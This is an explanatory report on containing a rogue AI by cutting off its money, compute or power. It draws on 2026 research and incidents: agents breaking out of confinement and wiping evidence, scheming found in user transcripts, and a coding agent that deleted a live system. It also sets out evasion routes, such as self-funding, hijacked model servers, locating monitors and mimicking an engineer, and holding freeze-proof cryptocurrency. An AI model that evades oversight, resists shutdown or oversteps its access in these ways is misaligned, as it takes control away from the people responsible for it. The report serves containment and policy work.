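# Choosing between financial, compute and physical chokepoints to contain a rogue AI

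## What a rogue AI needs and where its supplies can be cut

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside the control of its developer or operator and resists attempts to stop it. It is software, so it can act only while a machine runs it. That machine has an owner, a power supply and usually a network connection, and renting it costs money. People control all these supplies, which gives them a way to contain a rogue AI without outwitting it. Banks and payment firms can refuse its transactions, companies that rent out computing can close its accounts, and building operators can turn off the electricity. Research on containment is young, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, dates most of the work on handling such an incident, as opposed to preventing it, to the preceding year.

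A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and the same file can start ten thousand copies if there is enough compute. Compute means the hardware that models run on, mostly AI chips, and the use of that hardware. Stored weights that are not running are a dormant copy. Cutting off power or money stops a running copy but does not delete a dormant one.

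A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain where few parties control something that many users need and cannot easily replace. For example, a few cloud companies run the most capable models, so an agent that relies on such a model has to send every step of its reasoning through one of those companies (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that escapes and is deleted by its host the next day is rogue but does not meet this definition. Containment aims to keep an escape from reaching the point where it does.

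### From money to electricity

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chain of steps by which an AI could support itself financially, starting with income. The agent earns money by freelancing, trading or publishing articles, and keeps it in a self-custodial cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's key controls the funds, so the agent needs no company to manage them and no bank, which would require a human account holder.

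The agent uses that money to open an account at a compute provider, a company that rents out computing hardware or sells access to models running on it. If the agent has a copy of its own weights, it can rent hardware and load them. Otherwise it must pay another company for each answer from a model, and that company can stop it by closing the account. Either way, the model runs on a physical machine in a building, with a power feed and a network cable.

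Qu and colleagues write the condition for self-funding as an inequality. Over any given period, expected revenue must at least match the cost of running:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. An agent may not need to earn much to cover them. One agent in their account published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour, while one cheap model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. These are different systems and the comparison leaves out several of the costs, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Agents did poorly on harder work in the results they cite, succeeding on about 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real commissions. That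 figure is from 2025, and newer models have probably surpassed it.

An agent that has not spread depends on one host or on an account that someone opened with proof of identity. Qu and colleagues note that shutting down that instance can disable the agent however much money it has. The identity check is also an obstacle. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed passing such checks to obtain cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete.

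### Routes that skip a step

The chain describes a paying customer, but a rogue AI could instead use hijacked compute, meaning computing that someone uses without the owner's permission and without paying. Human criminals already do this. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and used a substantial amount of its credit on public models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Because the account was genuine and the charges went to its lawful owner, a check on new customers would have missed the theft, and a bank would have had little reason to suspect it. The provider is more likely to detect this kind of theft from a jump in usage, which it can notice well before any payment is due.

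A rogue AI may also never leave its developer's computers. AI companies run agents on their own hardware for coding and research, and an agent that diverts some of that capacity uses chips, power and a network that the developer already pays for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected their plausible robustness to grow substantially within months. The companies could redact their own information and could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, so the finding that rogue deployments would not be highly robust deserves some caution.

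A human might pay for a rogue AI's supplies, and to a bank this would look like somebody buying computing, whatever the person's reason. In ordinary use, an agent's sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment. The sponsor might carry on after losing control of the agent because it is profitable. Qu and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax, and they expect schemes that reward the developer to appear earlier than fully independent agents. Others might pay out of conviction. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that people with strong emotional attachments to AI systems will try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Others might pay because the AI has deceived them.

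Cutting off a supply constrains a rogue AI only if the AI cannot replace it. Freezing a wallet stops an AI that must pay for its next hour of computing, but not one that runs on stolen machines. Closing an account works only until the AI switches to another account or provider, or finds a sponsor. The value of a chokepoint therefore depends on how long the AI would take to replace the supply and how many alternatives defenders would have to close at the same time.

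Money and compute differ under this rule because an AI can do without money if it gets compute some other way, but it has no substitute for compute. Gruetzemacher's list of the infrastructure an advanced AI needs to function at global scale includes data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and power, but not money. Compute providers can't always stop a rogue AI, though, because they don't control plenty of the hardware it could use. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, rates it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, since frontier models are relatively small. If the model's weights leaked, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

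### Who holds each lever

Banks, payment firms and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency) control the financial chokepoint, and they can use it in two different ways. One is payment monitoring, which means watching transactions for suspicious patterns. For example, a wallet that buys server time from six providers in one night may lead investigators to the accounts, and through them to the machines. Monitoring takes nothing away from the AI, so it helps only if someone else acts on what it finds. Bollinger and colleagues treat billing anomalies and patterns in compute purchases as a complement to what defenders learn from network traffic.

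Payment blocking means refusing transactions or freezing funds. It denies the AI a resource, but the defender may lose some information, because a failed payment can alert the AI that someone is looking. Blocking fails whenever the AI can pay another way or doesn't need to pay. If it pays another way, monitoring can still help, as long as somebody is watching that channel too.

Compute providers use the compute lever when they refuse a customer, suspend an account or end a job. The physical lever is action on chips, buildings, electricity or network cables, regardless of the software involved. Some companies hold both levers. A cloud firm that owns its data centres can suspend a single account, or it can cut the power to a whole hall and interrupt service for the other customers there.

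Financial, compute and physical chokepoints can work even if a rogue AI cannot be deterred. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They doubt that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI would fit that description. A government that freezes another state's assets hopes to change that state's policy. Freezing a rogue AI's assets would work only through denial, by stopping the AI from buying what it needs. Generous and colleagues also warn that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect once a system can replicate and secure its own compute or energy. That warning applies to denial as well as deterrence, and is a reason to act early.

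Gruetzemacher sees more scope for deterrence, arguing that credible containment measures and sturdier infrastructure would make a takeover harder to plan and so might discourage an AI from trying. This is plausible for a system that reasons about its prospects, but the effect would depend entirely on whether defenders could actually stop a takeover. People who sponsor or shelter a rogue AI could instead be deterred by the threat of prison.

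### The threats to compare

The best chokepoint depends on how fast the AI moves, whether anyone knows about it and how many copies are running. If a takeover attempt lasts hours, there is time only for measures prepared and authorised beforehand. An AI that grows over months can be countered with court orders and by tracing payments, if someone suspects there is something to trace.

Bollinger and colleagues describe a form of concealment they call institutional compromise, in which an organisation legitimately deploys an AI that then goes beyond its intended limits while using the hardware and budget the organisation gives it. They treat this as the nearer-term priority for detection because today's AI systems already have the capabilities it requires. Such an AI is rogue in the full sense only if it also resists correction.

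A rogue AI with a handful of copies may depend on a handful of accounts. If it has thousands of copies spread over many providers and countries, each takedown (stopping a running copy or closing an account it depends on) removes a small part of the total, and the copies that defenders miss may be able to replace those they stopped.

Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial incidents, in which an AI intentionally works against human control, by the system's strategic capability and its entrenchment, or how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure.

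| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI (in a narrow sense) |
| Lower capability | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of replicating agents |

The self-exfiltration window is the short period between a highly capable system gaining independence and building redundant infrastructure. During this window, the system still relies on compute and network connections that defenders can identify, so a single provider that acts in time may be able to end the incident. The swarm is a population of modestly capable agents spread across cloud servers, consumer devices and other hardware. The agents copy themselves and adapt, and there are too many to remove easily.

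Gruetzemacher reserves the term "rogue AI" for the worst case, a sophisticated and entrenched system that has prepared countermeasures and may control money or physical assets. A nuisance rogue resists shutdown and could do real harm, but lacks the capability or access to be a serious containment problem.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of scope, so the matrix does not show whether anyone has noticed the AI. A hidden AI could fall in any of the four cells, yet detection is often what matters most when choosing between payment monitoring and a shutdown. He does note that the stronger measures rest on the assumption that the AI depends on infrastructure authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated adversary may already have moved onto consumer systems.

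### What had happened by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI that had paid for its own computing, spread beyond its developer's reach and outlasted efforts to stop it. Evidence on each of the abilities this would require changed quickly during the year. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It said long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, but that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

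That part of the assessment is probably out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November, conclude from evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Progress at research work does not, however, show how close AI systems are to surviving for months against active opponents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, also puts current capabilities below the level needed for loss of control, but it cites the February report for this and adds no new measurement.

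In June, Bollinger and colleagues could still write that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident of the kind they wanted to detect. In July, OpenAI agents trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News covered the break-in in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In September, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed it alongside wider patterns of agent risk across the industry.

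The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, reported another case, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence (Fortune, 2026). One commentator quoted in the magazine objected to the phrase "going rogue", arguing that the agents in the Anthropic case had done what people told them to do. The objection has some merit, because an agent that uses forbidden means to pursue an assigned goal has not necessarily resisted attempts to stop it.

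Sourbut writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that by October, AI systems had broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement. He described full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute's evaluations up to 2025 found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even though measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

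The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in and the British case were being evaluated, and their testers supplied the computing power. The agents did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or pay a bill to keep running, so a bank watching for an AI that buys its own servers would have found no such purchase.

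## Shutting off a rogue AI through compute providers

Every running copy of a rogue AI uses somebody's hardware, and the company that supplies the hardware can usually stop it, whereas a bank can notice the AI only if money moves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help to regulate AI, rates account suspension as highly feasible. Providers control their machines physically and through software, and they already cut off customers as part of normal business. Working out which account to suspend is harder, and depends on what the provider sells.

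Some providers rent out raw hardware, and customers load their own software onto it, which can include a model's weights. Others sell access to a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own machines and answering customers' requests. Large cloud companies often do both. The seller of a hosted model receives the text of each request, but a company that rents out hardware mostly sees that a machine is busy.

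### From opening an account to warning other providers

"Know your customer" rules require a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version for large-scale computing that covers the customer's identity, the people who ultimately own the company, its key staff and the stated purpose. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms use strong identity checks, or require proof that the customer is human, to slow a rogue AI's spread.

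An identity check gives the provider a person to contact and investigators a name to trace, but it doesn't show what will run on the machine. A person renting compute for a rogue AI can pass the check with their real identity, and someone with a stolen access key doesn't have to go through it.

Most proposals also exempt small customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have large providers refuse unverified users only above a set amount of compute. This spares ordinary businesses but also lets through an AI that needs few chips. Ansari reports a refinement by the researchers Egan and Heim, in which the provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. The count covers only one provider, so a customer refused there can divide its use among several others.

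Once the account is running, the provider has billing and operating records for it. According to Ansari, these already include the type of chips, the hours used, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Software can use such measurements to classify customers' work. In tests on cooperative systems, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

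That result is of limited help here, because a rogue AI mainly needs to run a model rather than train one. *Governing Through the Cloud* says providers could probably also recognise when customers run models at large scale. But a classifier identifies the kind of work, not who is directing it, so a rogue AI might look much like a company operating a chatbot. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

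Customer privacy is a firmer limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that a provider cannot verify the details of a workload, or block a particular model, without directly observing the customer's code or data. So even if defenders knew exactly which model had escaped, they couldn't just ask every cloud company to search for it. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, hides even more from the machine's owner. The study suggests that the same techniques could eventually help customers prove facts about their workloads without disclosing everything.

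A company that hosts the model can see much more of what the AI is doing. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Sysdig watched somebody use an exposed model server to power an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers recovered its whole design, including each stage of its work and the changes its developer made over a day. A company that sells access to a model could learn as much about a rogue agent using it, if the company inspected the agent's requests.

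Bollinger and colleagues note that some sellers let business customers turn off the logging of requests and answers, and delete any records that remain. If a rogue AI were working inside such a customer's account, the seller might still screen its requests as they arrive, but would have little to examine afterwards.

When something looks wrong, the provider can ask the customer to explain, as banks do with unusual transactions, or refer the matter to the authorities. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers generally keep information to themselves unless a legal process or a specific reporting duty requires disclosure. Asking the customer is less reliable when the provider suspects a rogue AI, because the AI may be the one that answers the email. It helps if the provider verified a human contact when the account was opened.

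False alarms are a practical obstacle. An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that, despite years of attempts, the industry "never really succeeded" at automatically flagging unusual server behaviour. Manually maintained lists of known threat patterns worked better, but providers have few rogue AI incidents from which to compile such a list.

Before suspending an account, the provider can reduce the customer's compute or stop one job while it investigates. If the account was hijacked, cancelling the stolen key may be enough, and the owner can keep working. Suspending the account stops everything on it, including the owner's legitimate services, but doesn't affect copies of the AI running elsewhere.

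A provider that switches off the machine immediately may also destroy evidence of what the agent was doing and which other accounts it was using. Bollinger and colleagues explain that an agent typically holds its current session in temporary memory and moves it to long-term storage when the session closes. Copying the memory and disks first preserves that evidence, but the agent runs a little longer unless the provider can freeze the machine while it copies. If the disks contain the model's weights, the provider then holds a dormant copy of the model and has to store it where nobody can start it.

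The last step is to warn other providers, since they can't see each other's customers. A useful warning would include the account's identity documents, payment details and network addresses. US companies currently have some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure preserves this protection only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Even with an extension, a warning about a rogue AI might not qualify if the AI had rented its servers under a sponsor's real name and had attacked nobody.

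### Hosted models as a detection point

Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most reliable way to detect an AI outside human control is through its access to hosted models. An agent that relies on one of the most capable models has to keep contacting the few cloud companies that run them, and these connections are in principle visible on the network even if their content is encrypted. They also expect this traffic to become more informative. AI systems increasingly gain ability from extra computation while working on a problem rather than from larger models, so the researchers think access to a hosted model will matter more and stealing weights will matter less.

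Their recommendation comes from a list of 12 observable traces, which they rate for feasibility and detection value.

| Observable trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of non-compliant or manipulative AI behaviour | High | High |
| Output far beyond what the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal the scope of the AI's activity | Medium | High |
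| Unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings that show institutional drift | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security and supply-chain information | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring preferences for certain domains, cloud providers or wording | Medium | Medium |
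| Anomalies in chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

Researchers have already used the trace at the top of the table on a large scale. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. These incidents occurred in ordinary use, and none showed an AI surviving independently. The method also requires a user who is present to share the transcript.

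The hosted-model argument has less evidence behind it than its prominence suggests. The study draws on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, but only four of those interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, described monitoring this traffic as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." Another, a software engineer, thought it would be futile to look for technical differences between agents and people. Bollinger and colleagues rate the method's feasibility as medium, because so many lawful programs contact the same companies that only unusual volume or timing stands out.

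The ratings mostly describe what an outsider could learn from public or partly public information. A provider can learn more, because it can link the traffic to an account and, if it hosts the model, read the requests. The rating for replication across infrastructure rises from low to high if regulators can obtain closed data. The argument is therefore a more persuasive case for model sellers examining their own traffic than for outsiders watching the network.

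Outsiders can see less as agents move onto local machines, as Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent keeps its files and tools on a local computer but sends its reasoning to a hosted model, the connections remain visible. If the model also runs locally, there is no seller or bill, and an outsider can find almost no traces. Several interviewees doubted that this would matter soon. One described models on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push capable systems further towards the cloud.

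A rogue AI that holds its own weights could run them on hardware rented from a cloud company, as well as on consumer hardware, without ever contacting a model seller. Cutting off access to hosted models therefore works best against agents that depend on someone else's model and least well against an AI that has escaped with its own weights, unless companies that rent out hardware also look for it.

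A company can still detect some AI agents running on its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents an open-source detector for agents that employees run without approval. It combines several weak signals about which program is running and which remote service it contacts, using records that Windows already keeps. It can detect even a short script that calls a hosted model, with no recognisable product installed. However, this works only on machines whose owners install a detector, and a rogue AI would have reason to prefer machines without one.

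### What the law requires

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule that would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run programmes to identify foreign customers. They would also have to determine whether foreigners were using US data centres to train AI models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

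The proposal relied on two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI law and policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if enacted, the rule would require identity checks only for foreign customers, so it would not cover a rogue AI with an American sponsor or a convincing American identity.

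Congress has since focused on remote access to advanced chips from abroad. US export controls restrict the sale of these chips to China but do not clearly cover remote rental of them, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. Cloud companies have operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has no authority to require a licence for this kind of access, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025).

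The Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS supports the idea but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

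The bill's supporters are worried about countries such as China and Russia, not rogue AI. The bill could still help indirectly, because a provider that needs a licence to serve certain customers has to find out who its customers are. But it would not by itself require anyone to check whether an AI is using a permitted customer's account.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari observes that developers report these figures themselves and that there is no independent technical way to check them. A threshold based on training also gives defenders little information about where a finished model is running, which they need to know after an escape.

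Providers can act without any of these laws. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that they can enforce their own terms of service and could expand those terms to cover AI safety. Their contracts therefore probably allow them to stop a rogue AI, but providers that would rather not look for one face little legal pressure to do so.

### An AI inside its developer's data centre

When a rogue AI runs on its developer's own machines, the developer is both provider and customer, so outside providers have nothing to suspend. The AI opens no new account, and there is no bill to attract attention. In principle the developer has the best view of what the AI is doing, since it controls the hardware and the model and can read the AI's requests. METR nevertheless found small rogue deployments plausible at the four companies it examined.

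The difficulty is that the agent already has authorized access. Bollinger and colleagues cite an incident in December 2025 in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent wasn't resisting control, but the incident shows how much damage an agent can do with access that nobody would have questioned. The cybersecurity director they interviewed expected a deceptive agent to first locate the monitoring tools and then use only approved software, so that its activity would look like an engineer's.

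Internal records might still expose it. The interviewees suggested watching for requests to parts of a system that nobody normally uses, or for a continuous rise in code execution while the agent saves less of its work. The developer's security staff would notice such signals long before a bank did, because the AI makes no payment in this case and the developer's spending on chips and electricity would look the same whether or not some of the capacity had been diverted.

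### An agent on hijacked model access

In October 2026 the security firm Symantec described an attack agent built to run on other people's AI models. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the company captured the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The instructions came with about 74 software tools and told the model to look for new targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

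Human operators built the agent to carry out their instructions, so it was not a rogue AI, even though it was meant to find its own targets. The decoy did not run the tools, so the capture documents the agent's design but not whether it would have succeeded. It does show in practice how an agent can obtain computing without being anyone's customer. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the operators pushed the cost onto the victim, stayed anonymous and avoided the account bans that a provider would impose for abuse. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests during the monitoring period, most of them scans for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed configuration files.

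How a compute provider can shut off a rogue AI depends on what the attacker has hijacked. If it is a key to a commercial model, the seller still receives every request, can notice the change in use and can cancel the key. The legitimate customer has a strong reason to help because the charges mount quickly. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that they could reach $46,000 a day in the worst case.

If a rogue AI is using a company's own model server that was left open to the internet, there may be no seller involved. Clark notes that such a server has no usage quota or billing, and that its owner would see only a heavier load and an open connection. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 exposed servers running one popular tool, in more than 130 countries. Requiring a login on these servers would deny free compute to criminals and any future rogue AI without burdening anyone entitled to use them.

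The number overstates the computing available to a highly capable AI. The hacking tool in Sysdig's case requested four openly available models, three of them small, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or fewer. An open server that can run a small model may be useless to an AI that needs many advanced chips to run each copy of itself, though the server could still support a swarm of weaker agents.

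The AI pays for nothing here either, because the victim pays the model seller or the electricity company. Both payments look normal apart from their size. Cryptocurrency mining brings in money that investigators may be able to trace when someone spends it, but the AI doesn't need that money to keep running.

### A provider that is abroad or won't cooperate

A provider may ignore a warning because the evidence doesn't convince it, local law doesn't require action or the customer is profitable. It may also be unclear whom to warn on a decentralised computing network, where software assigns work to machines that belong to many owners. *Ratio1* (2025), a paper from one such project, reports that Amazon Web Services suspends accounts for illegal content or attacks, but finds it unclear what happens after illegal activity on the decentralised networks it examined.

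Ratio1's answer is to identify the people who supply machines and deactivate those who don't meet its standards. The project is promoting its product, but the design at least gives someone the power to act. But checks on suppliers don't identify customers, and a rogue AI would more likely be a customer than a supplier.

Defenders can sometimes act without the provider's cooperation. If a foreign company resells capacity from a large US cloud provider, the US provider can suspend the reseller, though this would also interrupt the reseller's other customers. This is one reason it mattered that the 2024 proposal included foreign resellers. If the foreign company owns its hardware, defenders need its government's help or have to act on its chips, power or network connections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that even finding the right hardware could be very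 difficult or effectively impossible, particularly if many copies of the AI run on consumer machines.

This is also the only one of the three cases in which the AI would normally have to pay. A commercial provider that doesn't care who its customers are still wants their money, so a payment firm may be able to interrupt the AI's computing by blocking payments, even if the provider refuses to cut it off. Blocking payments wouldn't work if a state or a committed sponsor provided the computing for free.

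The payments might also be small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text) a day for about $75, an amount that would hardly stand out among a cloud company's receipts. They also caution that a rogue AI might not buy its compute through legitimate channels.

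## Watching and freezing a rogue AI's payments

Whether anyone can stop a rogue AI from paying for its compute depends on how it pays. A bank transfer passes through companies that know the payer's name and can refuse the payment, whereas a bitcoin payment need not pass through any company.

### Four ways to pay

A bank transfer usually involves the payer's bank and the seller's bank. Both know the names on the accounts, and either can refuse the payment. The bank that holds an account can also freeze the balance, for example when a court orders it to. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call this dependence on financial institutions a chokepoint, and note that governments have used it against money laundering and terrorist financing. A rogue AI cannot be a bank customer, so it would have to use the account of a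 sponsor, a victim or a company where it works. The bank can see that the account holder is buying computing and can give investigators the account holder's name.

A card payment goes from the seller's bank through a card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. An AI that loses one card can keep buying if it has another, although the owner of a stolen card will probably dispute the charges. A seller is more vulnerable than a buyer, because a seller whose bank drops it can't take cards from anyone.

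A stablecoin payment is an entry on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. The entry shows addresses instead of names. The issuer can block payments because it controls a blacklist in the program that records who owns the tokens. Once Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, blacklists an address, that address can no longer send USDT (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). Circle has a similar blacklist for its own token, USDC, which doesn't affect other tokens at the address.

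Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer. A holder who keeps them in a self-custodial wallet controls the keys and can pay others without an intermediary. The first company able to intervene is usually an exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, or a firm that stores customers' keys.

Holding a wallet's private key keeps the balance out of a bank's reach, but a stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens in a self-custodial wallet as easily as anywhere else.

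| Route | Who can see the payment | Who can refuse it, besides the seller | Who can freeze the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Both banks, with names | Either bank | The bank that holds the account |
| Card | The card issuer, the card network and the seller's bank | Any of the three | The bank behind the card |
| Stablecoin | Anyone, but only as addresses and amounts | The issuer, by blacklisting an address | The issuer |
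| Bitcoin or ether in a self-custodial wallet | Anyone, but only as addresses and amounts | Normally nobody | Normally nobody, until the coins reach an exchange or another company |

The new payment systems for AI agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins because their value is predictable, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a June survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of academic and industry researchers. A handful of regulated companies issue most stablecoins, so the most convenient money for an agent is money that a company can freeze. An agent that expected a freeze could hold bitcoin instead and accept the swings in price.

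Regulators concentrate on exchanges. Allen and colleagues trace this to guidance that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, issued in 2013. FinCEN treats exchanges as money transmitters, which have the duties of a financial business, but it doesn't apply this rule to people who only hold and spend cryptocurrency. An agent that pays directly from its own wallet to a seller's resembles one of those holders, and no company in between has a duty to check the agent. The agent needs an exchange only if the seller insists on ordinary money. Qu and colleagues point to services that already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency.

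### Reports that leave the payment alone

When a bank notices transactions that are unusual for the customer or have no apparent lawful purpose, it must usually file a suspicious-activity report with the government. Cryptocurrency exchanges in many countries have the same duty. The report names the account holder and describes the pattern, and investigators can combine it with reports from other banks. Filing the report doesn't stop the payment, and the bank may have weeks to file it. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer, which is an advantage against a rogue AI because declining the payment could alert it.

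However, these rules are meant to catch activity such as terrorist financing and laundering the proceeds of crime. An AI that earns money by writing code and spends it on servers doesn't fit those patterns. If a sponsor pays for the servers out of a salary, the payments look like spending on a hobby. A bank is more likely to file a report if the AI steals, or if its purchases are unusual for the account, such as when an inactive company suddenly rents servers from several providers in a week.

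Nobody has to file reports on a self-custodial wallet, but blockchain analytics firms help exchanges and the police trace money through the public record. Marino and Juels propose adapting existing fraud-detection tools to recognise AI agents by characteristic patterns in their transactions. They say this is hard because an address doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it, and a rogue AI that trades cryptocurrency in an ordinary way may be inconspicuous among other traders.

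### How far an issuer's freeze reaches

On 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a timeline from the analytics firm TRM Labs, which attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. The stablecoin issuer Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle, another issuer, froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Daodu reports that Tether's chief executive put the company's total at about $1.57 billion later that day.

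A second analytics firm, Elliptic, counted $2.85 billion frozen out of $6.43 billion stolen, or 44%, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Much of the rest was in cryptocurrencies that no issuer could freeze. TRM Labs found the thieves still holding more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. They also moved money out of tokens that issuers could freeze, and by 7 November they had converted about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin (EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)*, 2026).

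Frozen money isn't necessarily recovered. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that Binance would not confirm how much it had got back. By then the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin to coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to obscure who paid whom, and $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs says in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that further recovery depends on whether investigators find the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it.

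A little of the ether could be frozen. Daodu reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has emergency powers and froze 8,425 ether worth about $19 million. Whether anyone can freeze a coin may therefore depend on both the coin and the network that carries it.

Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion in total, working with over 360 law-enforcement agencies in 73 countries (채, 2026, *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*). If that total includes the Binance money, about a fifth of it was frozen in a single day. In November, Tether set up a task force with the blockchain network Tron and the analytics firm Chainalysis that aims to block criminal USDT before anyone reports it.

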